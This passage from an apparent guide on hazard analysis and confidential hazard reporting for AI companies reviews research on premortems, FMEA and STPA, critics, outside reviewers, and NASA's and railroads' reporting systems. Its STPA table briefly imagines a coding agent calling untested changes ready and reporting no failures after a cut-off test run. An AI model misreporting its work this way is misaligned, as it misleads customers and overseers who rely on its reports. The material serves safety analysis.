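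The 101 participants worked in teams of four to six. People in the same team influence one another, so the sample is better counted as 17 to 25 teams. The experiment also can't show which part of the premortem helped. People in an ordinary brainstorm usually call out their ideas, while people in a premortem write in silence and take turns reading. The advantage might therefore have come from the silent writing, which a company could add to any risk meeting, and not from imagining the failure.

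The bigger problem with applying this result to AI developers is that these engineers had no stake in the torpedo. They had not built the fuse, and no bonus depended on it. Gallop and colleagues credit the premortem partly with overcoming "deliberate ignorance", but people reviewing a stranger's plan have little reason to ignore its flaws. The experiment shows that a premortem can help people who are willing to look for flaws. The effect could be larger or smaller for people who would rather not find any.

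Army cadets at Michigan Technological University did test their own plans. *Premortem light* (2016) reports early results from 48 of the eventual 52 cadets. Each small team completed six unfamiliar field challenges, using a shortened premortem for three and its usual way of checking a plan for the other three. With the premortem, the teams made fewer errors, were less prone to fixate on a problem, and took no longer overall. Because each team was compared with itself, the result can't be due to stronger teams happening to get the premortem.

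This is encouraging, because the cadets had to face the consequences of their plans and the researchers could count what went wrong. But the cadets knew which method they were using and may have tried harder with the new one. They also found out within minutes whether a plan worked, whereas the harm from an AI system may take months to appear, and a developer who ignored a warning may have moved to another team by then.

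### What the project records can and can't show

EFCOG reviewed almost eight years of premortems on real work at the Savannah River nuclear site. Participants identified 1,232 risks in 39 sessions of about three hours each. The number of risks per session ranged from 11 to 60, with an average of 32. Of the 425 risks that reached the projects' risk registers, 313 (74 percent) came from premortems. Staff found the other 112 later, in reviews that went through each project element by element, such as design, construction and testing.

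Without a control group, nobody can tell how much of the 74 percent was due to the premortem method. The premortem came first, so its share includes the obvious risks, which any sensible method would have found. The later reviewers could add only what was left. If the teams had started with the element-by-element review, that review might have found 74 percent and the premortem 26. Testing this would have required a comparable set of projects that began with another method.

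EFCOG nevertheless concludes that premortems bring out risks "far more efficiently than other techniques". It gives no times or counts for the other techniques, saying only that they produce "a fraction" of the risks. It also doesn't report how many of the 1,232 risks came true, so a session with 60 entries was not necessarily better than one with 11.

The premortems missed the other 26 percent, at least 112 risks, and the real number is higher if the later reviews missed any too. EFCOG graded the risks from 19 projects and put 19 percent of the premortems' findings in its two most serious categories. The proportion was about the same for the later reviews' findings, which suggests that roughly 20 of the 112 missed risks were serious. The later reviewers knew more about the projects, and some of those risks may have been impossible to see at the start. Even so, an AI team that holds one early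 premortem and considers its list finished would probably leave out some of its worst hazards.

A much smaller record, from a software project, is closer to AI work. *Identifying and Addressing Risks in the Early Design of a Sociotechnical System* (2022), by Bettin, Steelman and colleagues, describes two premortems on their own project, a device that connects rural people with little computer experience to a human tutor by video. The team's software developers and human-factors specialists had worried about different parts of the system. In about an hour and a half, the six team members listed 30 ways the system could fail, including a borrower secretly damaging the device or putting malware on it, and a librarian making it sound hard to use. They also proposed 33 solutions, 15 of which no member had considered before.

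Bettin and colleagues had no comparison group, and the team itself judged which of its ideas were new. Veinott, who has run several of the experiments on premortems, led the sessions. Bettin and colleagues warn that a premortem doesn't guarantee a complete list, and that in high-hazard work it should supplement more deliberate methods.

More project records would help, but people who hold premortems may not want to keep any. Miller and Rosenblum held theirs quietly within a trusted group and wrote nothing down, because a leak to the press or Congress could have undermined support for the strategy under review. An AI company with a frank list of its product's dangers has a similar worry. Secrecy may have made those discussions more honest, but without records nobody can check which warnings were right.

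### Blaming causes outside the team

Self-serving attribution is a serious problem for a premortem, because a team that blames the imagined failure on bad luck learns nothing about its own system. Gandhi, Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer tested for it in 2021 with 2,345 participants. They ran a small pilot and three preregistered studies, whose plans they had recorded in advance.

| Task | Participants | Paid according to the outcome |
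|---|---|---|
| Predicting basketball playoff results | 937 | Yes |
| Predicting fantasy football results | 708 | Yes |
| Achieving a health goal | 615 | No |
| Solving anagrams (pilot) | 85 | Yes |

Participants first made a prediction or set a goal. Some then did a premortem. Depending on the study, others imagined that they had succeeded, imagined an outcome without hearing whether it was good or bad, or did no exercise. The exercises asked for at least two reasons for the imagined outcome. Afterwards, participants could try to improve their results, for example by doing research or changing a prediction. They also rated their confidence.

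The premortem lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success, which agrees with the student experiments. But people who did the premortem also attributed more of the outcome to things like luck and the weather, and less to their own skill or effort. Gandhi and colleagues found no differences between the groups in taking action to improve the results.

This is the largest body of evidence on premortems, and the preregistration makes the results less likely to be a chance pattern in the data. Some of the blame placed on outside causes may have been accurate, though. A basketball fan whose prediction fails because a star player gets injured has no reason to look for a personal flaw. The comparison with imagined success is also hard to interpret, because part of the gap could come from people claiming too much credit when they imagine succeeding, and not from excuses in the premortem.

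The participants also worked alone, so no colleague could object. In a team, if an engineer blames the model supplier, a colleague may point out that the team skipped its own tests. But if everyone on the team was involved in skipping the tests, they may all agree to blame the supplier. The finding about action is also limited, because Gandhi's participants could choose whether to act, whereas a well-run premortem gives each risk an owner and a deadline. That should produce more action, but these studies didn't test it.

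Attention to outside causes could be useful for AI hazards. Developers don't control fraudsters and rarely mention them in model cards, so a premortem that makes people think about outsiders might help fill that gap. But the same shift of attention could cause developers to overlook flaws they introduced themselves, such as the copied database password in the invented example.

A later version appeared in the Academy of Management's 2022 proceedings and won an award there for its practical implications. Gandhi's May 2024 CV still listed the project as research in progress, and the 2025 CV mentions it only under talks and awards, with no journal article. It is therefore too early to treat the result as settled, but it is worth acting on where a precaution is easy to take.

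One easy precaution is for the facilitator to ask each person, while everyone is writing in silence, to include at least one reason that starts with "We decided" or "We never checked". Someone who wrote "An attacker got in" would then also have to write something like "We decided to give the sandbox a live password." This precaution is untested. People might admit only harmless decisions, like "We decided to start testing in June and not May". It could also backfire in a team where everyone knows that the manager made the decision in question. Researchers could test it by repeating Gandhi's studies with an extra group that gets the instruction, then comparing the groups on the reasons they give and what they do next.

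### Ideas people had and secrets they kept

The experiments show that premortems lower people's confidence in a plan, and that people give more reasons for an outcome when they treat it as certain than when they treat it as possible. The evidence that premortems improve risk identification or performance is promising, but it rests mainly on the torpedo and cadet experiments. None of these studies tested AI developers. Some AI researchers have used the idea for a different purpose. *InvThink* (2025), for example, applies premortem reasoning to language models to make them safer.

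The studies also didn't measure whether a premortem gets people to disclose what they are deliberately withholding. The students knew only what the researchers had told them about the lockdown plan and the password email, and the engineers had all read the same torpedo plan, so when they gave more reasons, they were most likely having new ideas. The evidence that a premortem would get an engineer to report a leak they have kept quiet about since March is mostly anecdotal, like Klein's story about the slow algorithm and the shortcut its developers hadn't mentioned.

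A company therefore has some evidence that premortems help when motivated reasoning keeps people from taking a possible failure seriously, but almost none that they help when engineers already know about hazards and are afraid to report them. To test this, an experiment would have to tell some participants about a flaw that the others don't know about, give them a reason to hide it, and count how many wrote it down.

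## Checking the team's list with guide words, critics and outside reviewers

A premortem list contains only what people thought of that day. At Savannah River, 26 percent of the risks on the registers came from later element-by-element reviews. To find what people didn't think of, safety engineers work from a description of the system. They list its parts or actions and apply the same few prompts, called guide words, to each one. Typical guide words are "missing" and "too late."

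### Going through the system piece by piece

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) examines a system one component at a time. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) sets out the steps for people who build machine-learning systems. The team lists what each component has to do and every way it could fail to do it. For each failure, the team records the effect, the cause and what would reveal it, then scores severity, likelihood and detection from 1 to 10. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number and addresses the failures with the highest numbers first.

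A failure that nobody would catch must get the highest detection score, 10. Rismani and colleagues describe the scale as running from least to most likely to be detected, which would push well-monitored failures up the list. Multiplying the scores can also mislead. A catastrophe that scores 10 for severity, 2 for likelihood and 5 for detection gets 100, and so does a nuisance that scores 4, 5 and 5. A team should therefore look at the most severe failures separately, whatever their combined score.

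The scores are guesses. One researcher told Rismani and colleagues that for some serious concerns, nobody knows whether the likelihood is 10 percent or 90. In the *Farsight* study, three raters scored the likelihood that an AI email tool would leak data from other people's emails as 3, 1 and 2 on a four-point scale.

FMEA works best when harm comes from a part that breaks. An AI agent can cause harm even when every part works as designed, and systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) suits that case better. The team first agrees on which losses it wants to prevent and whose losses they are. It then draws the control structure, which shows who or what instructs what, and what feedback comes back. For each instruction, or control action, the team asks how it could be unsafe if it were missing, wrong, mistimed or of the wrong duration. Finally, the team works out what could cause each unsafe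 version.

The invented coding agent is again the example, this time after the company has released it. One of its control actions is to run the customer's tests on a change before proposing it. The loss to prevent is a customer approving a change that destroys records.

| Prompt | Unsafe version of "run the tests" | How it could happen | What the team should require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | The agent proposes a change it never tested | The sandbox doesn't start, and the agent calls the change ready anyway | Every proposal carries a test record |
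| Wrong | The tests run against the live database | The setup script copied the live password | The sandbox can reach only a copy of the database |
| Mistimed | The agent tests one version and proposes a later one | It tidies the code after the tests pass | The record matches the exact version proposed |
| Wrong duration | The run stops early, and the agent reports no failures | Slow database tests come last and hit a time limit | An unfinished run counts as a failed one |

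The team had already found the password in the premortem. Nobody had written a slip about the late edit or the shortened test run, and both are easy to overlook because the tests that ran passed in both cases. The team can also apply the guide words to the customer's approval, which is another control action. For example, a customer might approve a change before the tests have finished.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a language-model system that helps safety engineers do hazard analysis, a kind of tool they normally don't analyse. The controllers include the model, a layer that validates its output and the on-call engineer. Applying the four prompts to their actions revealed a model call that nobody logs, a report emailed while validation errors are unresolved, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. An AI company could easily overlook hazards in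 its own evaluation software in the same way.

STPA covers only what is in the team's diagram. If the diagram doesn't include a fraudster who signs up as a customer, none of the four prompts will lead to fraud, so the team has to add hostile users deliberately. Even a complete list of hazards doesn't guarantee good decisions. Engineers used FMEA on the space shuttle, and the people who approved the *Challenger* launch knew about the problem with the O-rings.

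### What practitioners made of hazard analysis

Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies in the summer of 2022. Each participant heard a five-minute explanation of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), with a car tire as the example, and another of system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), with a new surgical technique as the example. They then talked through how the method might work on a system they had assessed. Participants strongly agreed that both methods would give their work a structure it lacked. Several doubted that anyone could divide a large AI model into functions, and one said it was very hard to get people to write down a model of the entire system. A product manager thought companies would need to hire "an entirely new type of person".

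These were first impressions, and nobody counted hazards. Only two of the 30 people were engineers, and all 30 specialized in the ethical risks of machine learning, so they were more likely than most developers to welcome a new procedure. Their worry about dividing up a model matters less for an agent, because its tools and permissions give the team a list of actions to start from.

Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022), in *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, asked eight people how their organizations analyzed hazards. They had approached 37 people, and two of the eight wanted to see the questions first to make sure they could discuss the subject. Martelaro and colleagues suspect the topic is sensitive because knowing about a risk can create liability. Some organizations had avoided looking for hazards for that reason. Only one interviewee described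 a formal process that the company tracked, and teams mostly kept their analyses in spreadsheets.

One interviewee had worked at a company where employees could report a potential failure in writing and receive a bonus if it later occurred. This gives people a reason to speak up, but an engineer who reports a problem that is fixed before it causes a failure earns nothing. A company could instead pay when a test confirms the hazard, so that nobody gains from leaving it in place. Martelaro and colleagues had no data on whether the bonus brought in more reports.

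A consultant complained that some organizations did hazard analysis mainly to placate newer staff. Such an analysis could look thorough on paper, so it should be judged, like a premortem, by whether the release plan changed.

Another interviewee, a systems engineer, said that other engineers might hold back details from a safety team they thought was not "technical enough". On one team, the designer was typically absent from hazard discussions "because he doesn't have AI in his title", though he might well have known how users misread the product. Going through a diagram box by box doesn't help if the people who understand those parts of the system are absent or withhold what they know.

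Time was the other obstacle. One company liked the thinking a new method encouraged but found the method too complicated for its schedule. Another interviewee said the work had to start again as soon as it was finished. An AI team can reduce the burden by analysing the riskiest actions in full once, then analysing only the actions affected by a new tool, permission or model.

### Tools and templates that suggest harms

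Software can go through the combinations for the team. *AHA! Facilitating AI Impact Assessment by Generating Examples of Harms*, by Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, describes an early tool for people deciding whether to deploy an AI system. The tool, AHA! (Anticipating Harms of AI), pairs each common kind of AI misbehaviour with each group of people it might affect and writes a short scenario for each pair. Crowd workers and a language model then describe the possible harms. This produced 4,113 harms for five proposed uses of AI. Together, the crowd and the model gave more varied answers than either did alone.

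The nine responsible-AI professionals who examined the results found affected groups and harms that they believed they would have missed. They disagreed about whether to consult AHA! at the start or as a second check, and pointed out that it could replace the work of thinking up harms with the demanding work of reviewing them. That problem has probably grown, since current models can quickly produce a long list, and a person skimming hundreds of harms can easily dismiss the inconvenient ones.

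Newer tools narrow the search. *RiskLens* describes BLIP, which collects undesirable consequences of technology from online articles. ExploreGen generates possible uses of a technology and sorts them by the risk categories of the EU's AI Act. In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026), an AI joins the team's brainstorm and adds one risk at a time, in under ten words, tagged with one of six categories, such as malicious use. The AI's instructions rule out entries like "Creates bias in the system" and give "Misclassifies resumes from non-English names as lower quality" as a good example.

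In *AI Mismatches*, Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) recommend that teams start looking for hazards before anyone writes code. A team compares how well a model must perform for the product to be safe with how well it can realistically perform. Moderately accurate speech recognition is enough for voicemail, because people can usually understand a transcript with a few errors, but a court needs the exact words. Saxena and colleagues drew the factors behind such gaps from 774 AI cases, 261 of which involved harm, and arranged these factors in seven matrices on which a team can place its idea.

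A team should have less reason to defend an idea on paper than a finished product, because the idea is easier to give up. But Saxena and colleagues tried the matrices on only six case studies. They also excluded deliberate misuse, such as deepfake pornography, so a team that relied on the matrices would still overlook it, and this is the most visible gap in the model cards.

Many companies use impact-assessment templates, which are forms with questions about a system's purpose, users and possible harms. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) had teams in a classroom fill in one of three well-known forms for an imaginary video chatbot, which was either general-purpose or designed to screen job candidates. The forms showed some potential to help people imagine harms and ways to reduce them, but these teams had nothing to lose by answering frankly. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025)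 lists several more templates, including Microsoft's. Developers who think responsible AI (RAI) doesn't apply to their model are unlikely to fill in any of them.

Practitioners also bring their own ideas of harm to the form. While teaching AI ethics at a prominent AI organization, De Miguel Velazquez (2025), in *Beyond Templates*, noticed that some people worried mainly about artificial general intelligence and competition with China, and others about bias and overreliance. Two such people could fill in the same form for the same product and list few of the same hazards. In earlier work, De Miguel Velazquez found that 69 percent of real-world AI harms arose in the interaction between people and AI, yet under 10 percent of safety evaluations in 2024 dealt with that interaction. *Beyond Templates* is a plan for interviews and a survey, so it has no results yet on how much assumptions affect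 what people write. It cites a systematic review which found that researchers usually test whether these tools are easy to use, not whether they achieve their purpose.

### Listing the weaknesses in one's own case

An engineer can read "the test run may stop early" in a table and sincerely conclude that it would rarely matter. A longer list won't fix this, because the problem is motivated reasoning.

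Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) reported two experiments with 150 participants in *Considering the opposite*, one on how people judge new evidence about a social issue and the other on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Prompting people to consider the opposite possibility corrected their bias better than telling them to be fair and unbiased. An engineer looking at a bad test result can ask, "Would I have called this sample too small if the agent had passed?"

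In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) paired 98 business students as plaintiff and defendant in a mock lawsuit, a $100,000 claim over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Both sides read the same 27 pages and guessed what a judge had awarded. They then had 30 minutes to settle, and each side lost $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes they took. The outcome counted towards their grades. Before negotiating, half the pairs read that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and each person in those pairs then listed the weaknesses in theirs.

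| | Usual procedure (26 pairs) | Listed own weaknesses (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average gap between the two sides' guesses of the award | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

That is nine pairs that failed against one. With so few pairs, the true effect could be much smaller, but the difference in guesses is consistent with it. In an earlier experiment, the researchers had only told disputants about the bias, and it made no difference. People expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves. A training slide on motivated reasoning is therefore unlikely to help an AI team much.

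This experiment is closer to a developer's situation than the torpedo study, because the students had a stake in one answer. But they had held it for less than an hour, whereas a developer may have spent a year on the system. Settling also doesn't show that the two people are right. There is some evidence from professionals. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts in a real-world setting were less swayed by a suggested number once they had listed arguments against it.

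Neither the opponent nor the judge saw the students' private lists, so the students risked nothing by being honest. If engineers have to enter their lists directly in the risk register, they may leave out whatever would embarrass them or delay the release, and organizational pressure would then affect this exercise too. Each engineer could instead list the weaknesses in the case for release on paper that nobody collects, then rate how serious each open hazard is and give the team only the ratings and the reasons for them. The team would lose some of what people wrote, but the ratings should be more honest.

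### Assigned critics and sincere ones

A devil's advocate is someone assigned to attack the favoured plan in a meeting, whatever they privately think of it. Researchers often compare this with dialectical inquiry, in which people argue for a rival plan built on opposite assumptions. Charles Schwenk pooled the early experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis. Valacich and Schwenk later summarised past research in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* as showing that both techniques work better than taking an expert's recommendation without any conflict.

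*Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviewed 52 studies from five decades. Experiments favoured the devil's advocate, while studies inside organizations favoured dialectical inquiry. The experiments mostly used students and had no real leader in the room. That is a serious gap for anyone worried about hierarchy, because students who criticized a plan didn't risk a bad performance review from its author.

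The critic may also make the team less willing to accept the decision. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989), a laboratory study of middle managers, found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than seeking consensus, but that the managers accepted those decisions less readily. An AI team that grudgingly agrees to a delay may look for ways around it.

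Sincere disagreement seems to work better than assigned disagreement. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared a person who really held a minority view with three versions of a devil's advocate. Groups with the sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than groups with any of the three. Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that people can't properly argue with somebody who is pretending, whereas a real opponent makes them think. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three, and found that real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their favourite option.

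A company can find out who already has sincere doubts, even though it can't order anyone to have them. Before the release meeting, the facilitator can ask each person to write down privately how likely they think a serious incident is in the first six months. If seven people write 2 percent and one writes 30 percent, the person who wrote 30 should explain their reasons first, if they are willing.

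If team members aren't willing to raise concerns openly, assigning someone to be devil's advocate may still be useful. An engineer who is afraid of the product lead can raise a real concern in that role and let everyone assume it is part of the job. However, colleagues who think the critic is acting have less reason to take the criticism seriously. The experiments on dissent measured the quality of thinking, not the speaker's safety, so they don't show which matters more for a frightened team.

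### What an outside reviewer sees and misses

Outsiders have the clearest advantage in judging how serious a known hazard is. The ethicists and social scientists in Rismani and colleagues' interviews often worked outside the product teams, whose members are rewarded for launching products. In Babcock and colleagues' earlier experiments, people who read the case before learning which side they were on showed no self-serving bias. A reviewer can get some of the same protection by reading the raw test results and writing down a verdict before hearing the team's conclusion. But a consultant who hopes to be hired again also has a stake in the outcome, and may already have it when they start reading.

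Outsiders also know things that the team doesn't. *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction* (Katzman, Dillahunt and Green, 2025) describes a hypothetical chatbot for US veterans waiting to see a mental-health counsellor. It could have two problems that a test of whether the model answers correctly wouldn't reveal. Transgender veterans might point out that the chatbot handles some subjects badly, and someone who looks beyond the software might notice that managers could cite its heavy use to justify cutting appointments with human counsellors.

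The outsider doesn't know the system's history, such as the shortcut behind the copied password, and a slide deck and two demonstrations wouldn't reveal it. One product manager told Rismani and colleagues that it takes time to find the right people, bring them up to date and get them to help. A busy team can shorten the briefing, but the review will then miss whatever the team left out.

Someone from another product team in the same company is often a good compromise. That person can read the code on the first day and has no bonus that depends on the release, but shares the company's habits and hopes. The company needs reviewers from outside to look for harms to people unlike its staff. It should bring them in before the release, not only after an accident, as happened with the Hugging Face incident.

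The reviewer's position matters as much as their knowledge. Some of the people Rismani and colleagues interviewed worked where ethical review was optional, and some reviewers had no power to act on what they found. The experiment on bad-news reporters suggests that a review would be harder to ignore if it were part of somebody's official role. Katzman and colleagues recommend deciding how the team will respond before anyone starts looking for harms, because computer scientists often name possible harms but rarely discuss how to reduce them. The company could agree in advance that if a test finds any way for the coding agent to reach live customer data, the release will wait until a repeat test finds none.

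Before writing anything, the reviewer should talk to each engineer alone and ask, "If you wanted to find something wrong with this system, where would you look?" An engineer can answer "the setup script" without admitting they wrote it. Whether they then explain about the password depends on what they think the reviewer will do with their name.

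## How to build an anonymous or confidential hazard-reporting channel

An engineer who tells a visiting reviewer about the copied password has to trust that person to be discreet. A reporting channel has published rules, so the engineer knows in advance who will read the report, who will learn who wrote it, and when the company may still punish the writer. The channel helps mainly when organizational pressure keeps engineers quiet, and does little when an engineer sincerely believes the password doesn't matter.

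The main model is NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which has collected reports from US pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others since 1976. US railroads adapted it for their Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS). A close call is, roughly, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not.

### Named, confidential and anonymous reports

Unlike a confidential channel, an anonymous channel hides the reporter's name even from the person who receives the report. People often use the two terms interchangeably, so an engineer should find out which kind a channel is before starting to write a report.

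| | Named | Confidential | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to report | Low where people fear their manager | Depends on trust in the recipient | Needs the least trust, though details may still identify the author |
| Follow-up questions | Anyone can ask the author | The recipient can ask | Possible only if the author comes back to answer |
| False or mistaken reports | Readers can question the author | The recipient can question the author | The recipient has to check the claim without help |
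| Feedback | Direct | Through the recipient | Through a shared mailbox or a notice to all staff |

Anonymity should appeal most to people who are afraid to report, but it is unclear how many more reports it brings in. The aviation and railroad systems don't show this, because both are confidential rather than anonymous. It also matters who runs the channel. Railroad unions told Fortune (2024) that workers were reluctant to use the railroads' own safety hotlines because they feared retribution.

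The biggest drawback of anonymity is losing the chance to ask the reporter questions. A report such as "The agent deletes things it shouldn't" gives a security engineer very little to investigate. Some anonymous channels provide a mailbox where the reporter can log in later with a case number and password to answer questions, but this works only if they remember and still care. Having a reporter's phone number doesn't guarantee an answer either. *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System* (Multer, Safar and colleagues, 2024) reports that only about 50 to 60 percent of railroad workers respond when NASA calls for more detail.

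False reports are less of a problem with hazards than with accusations. If someone reports that a setup script copies a password, anyone can open the script and check, without knowing who sent the report. But if someone reports that a manager moved a safety threshold after seeing the test results, the recipient needs to know who saw this and how.

A sensible default for an AI company is a confidential channel with an anonymous option. Most people who report hazards can then answer follow-up questions, and those who don't trust anyone with their identity can still report.

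### How NASA handles a report

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop in Virginia on its approach to Dulles Airport, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. They told United, which warned its own pilots. There was no system for passing such a warning to other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

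The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) fines pilots and suspends their licences. NASA's *ASRS*, a paper making the case for confidential reporting, explains that the FAA quickly recognized that this role would put people off reporting hazards to it. The FAA therefore pays for the reporting system, and NASA, which can't punish anyone, runs it. The analysts know the work because they include active and retired pilots and retired controllers. NASA doesn't let them hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline, so they don't answer to anyone the reports might embarrass.

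Each ASRS report form has a strip at the top with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens next. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If it describes an urgent hazard, they send an alert without identifying details to whoever can fix it. They may phone the reporter with questions, and they group reports about the same event. Finally, they send the strip back to the reporter, remove all identifying details from the record and destroy the original report.

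The report is therefore confidential while NASA is working on it and anonymous afterwards. The person who filed it has a time-stamped receipt, and NASA keeps no copy of their name. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) states that there had been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

The receipt matters because it can save a pilot from a penalty. The FAA doesn't use these reports as evidence against anyone, except where they concern crimes or accidents. If it learns of a violation some other way, it may still record the violation, but it won't impose a fine or a suspension if the pilot meets four conditions:

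- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in an earlier enforcement action within the past five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names still attached. This is a serious exception to confidentiality, but people can find out about it before they submit a report. An AI company could make a similar exception, protecting an engineer who copied a password by mistake and reported it promptly, but not one who stole customer data. It is unclear whether such a promise would hold up in a legal dispute.

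ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now generally receives more than 10,000. It has received more than 2.3 million in total. In February 2026 it received 8,846, of which 53 percent came from airline and air taxi pilots and only 260 from mechanics. NASA issued 36 alerts that month, or one for every 246 reports. A company that opens a channel should expect to read many reports for each urgent one.

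NASA can't order anyone to fix a problem, but some recipients act on its alerts. After an alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, a representative said the airport would enlarge the painted X on a closed piece of pavement and move it closer to the runway edge. After another, the FAA found that two of its charts showed different directions for a holding pattern, and arranged to correct them.

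### What happened when railroads copied the system

At a railroad, a report goes to NASA, which removes the reporter's name and passes the report to a peer review team that usually includes workers, managers and federal inspectors. The team looks for causes and recommends changes. *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) followed four pilot sites for five years each. Derailments fell by 20 to 41 percent at three of them, although some of the decreases may not have been statistically significant.

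The fourth site had more than three times as many reports per eligible worker as any other site, but no measurable gain in safety. Many of its reports gave little detail. Workers there distrusted management, and some seemed to treat a report as a "get out of jail free" card. In one dispute, a worker lost six months of work over an offence connected to a report. The site left the programme when the pilot ended. Ranney and colleagues conclude that detailed reports are more useful than numerous ones.

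At one site, derailments fell by 30 percent while workers were using the system heavily. When they stopped reporting trains that had run through misaligned switches, derailments caused by such switches returned to roughly their old rate. This is better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison because a general improvement in railroad safety would not easily explain the pattern, though something else could have changed at the same times.

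The evaluation had no randomly chosen comparison sites, and its lead researchers worked for the US Department of Transportation, which also ran the programme. Multer and colleagues later looked at a comparison of accident rates at participating and non-participating railroads. Participating railroads had lower rates in some cases but not consistently, and the comparison couldn't rule out other causes.

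The largest freight railroads promised to join in March 2023, after a derailment released toxic gases in Ohio. By September 2025, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2025), none had fully joined, although BNSF and Norfolk Southern had started trials. One obstacle was discipline for repeat offences. The railroads' trade group told Fortune that the aviation system lets companies discipline workers who report the same violation twice in five years, and it wanted a similar rule. However, the FAA's published condition concerns earlier violations that the agency has established, not earlier reports.

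The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) describes a trial at three terminals of one large freight railroad. Workers doubted that the system would protect them, and their reports often lacked the detail that the review teams needed. The trial was due to last 12 months, the same length as earlier safety initiatives that the railroad had dropped, though the railroad later extended it to about 18 months. An AI company that announces a six-month trial of a reporting channel may face similar doubts, because engineers have little reason to take a risk for a scheme that could soon end.

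### Setting up a channel at an AI company

The company first has to tell people what to report. "Safety concerns" is too vague, because an engineer who thinks the agent just has a bug won't think of it as one. A short list of examples works better: the agent reached data it didn't need, a test passed for the wrong reason, a safeguard failed but another one caught the problem. The list should include near misses and end by inviting people to report anything they're unsure about. The reporting page should also state the exceptions, such as crimes, before people start their reports.

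The person who receives hazard reports should be outside the project's management line, with no say over the reporter's pay and no bonus that depends on the release. They also need enough technical knowledge to understand the reports. At a large company, two experienced engineers in a separate safety or audit office could do this. A small company might pay a retired engineer or share a recipient with other small companies. A law firm could keep reporters' names confidential, but it would need an engineer to read the reports.

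Keeping the channel inside the company has drawbacks. According to NASA's paper on confidential reporting, worries about legal liability can distort investigations in airline-run programmes, and a company may be tempted to suppress reports that make it look bad. But an internal channel can collect details that would mean little to outsiders, and the company can tailor its response. An AI company could get some of the benefits of both internal and external reporting by running its own channel and sending copies of the reports, with names removed, to an outside body. Most airlines with their own programmes send their data to NASA.

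The form should be short and start with the story. On the railroad form, the narrative comes last, and Multer and colleagues report that tired workers may give it the least care. They suggest testing a version that puts it first. An AI company's form could ask these questions:

- What happened, or what could happen?
- Is it still going on?
- How could somebody else see it for themselves?
- How many other people know each of these facts?
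- May we contact you, and how?

The fourth question is meant to help the recipient protect the author, who knows best which details are dangerous. The last question is there because the author probably won't answer a call from an unknown number while surrounded by colleagues.

Two people should read each report, as at NASA, so that the decision doesn't depend on one reader's hopes for the product. If the hazard is harming customers now, five working days is too long, and the recipient should alert somebody who can switch the feature off that same day. Other reports can wait for a weekly meeting, with a deadline before the next release. The recipient should record why they set any report aside, because motivated reasoning can affect the people who read reports as well as those who write them.

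Anyone who reports a hazard should get a reply within a few days and another when the company has decided what to do. If it decides to do nothing, the second reply should give the reason, because the person who reported the hazard may know a fact that makes the reason wrong. In the railroad pilots, workers told Ranney and colleagues that without news of changes they weren't sure their reports mattered. Feedback also encouraged them to give more detail.

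Finally, the company should share the lesson with its other teams. At the freight railroad in the 2026 evaluation, one terminal found outdated terminology and corrected it locally. The review team thought other terminals probably had the same problem but didn't recommend a wider fix. An AI company could make the same mistake by fixing a script in one agent's sandbox and leaving the same script in three other products.

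Lessons may also need to reach people outside the company, as Flight 514 showed. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues wrote in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) that public databases of AI incidents covered harm from deployed systems but not near misses. They proposed that developers report near misses to governments, independent experts and one another. Developers would receive others' reports only if they contributed their own. Commercially sensitive details of how a model works would go only to governments.

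A published lesson may still not reach the people who need it. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the railroad reporting system fell short of leading practice in communicating safety information to the industry. NASA's monthly aviation newsletter is a better model. It prints excerpts from reports as stories that pilots can learn from, and typically gets more than 1.5 million reads a year.

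### When a detail gives the author away

Removing the reporter's name may not be enough to hide who they are in a small group, such as an AI team of eight. People at very small railroads told Multer and colleagues that managers could easily work out who had written a report from the time of day or the type of job.

Suppose four engineers know about the copied password and one of them reports it. If the product lead sees the report's exact wording and has no other clues, the lead has a one-in-four chance of guessing who reported it. The other three are also at risk, because an angry manager may punish the wrong person. The recipient can enlarge the group of suspects by making the report less specific before sharing it.

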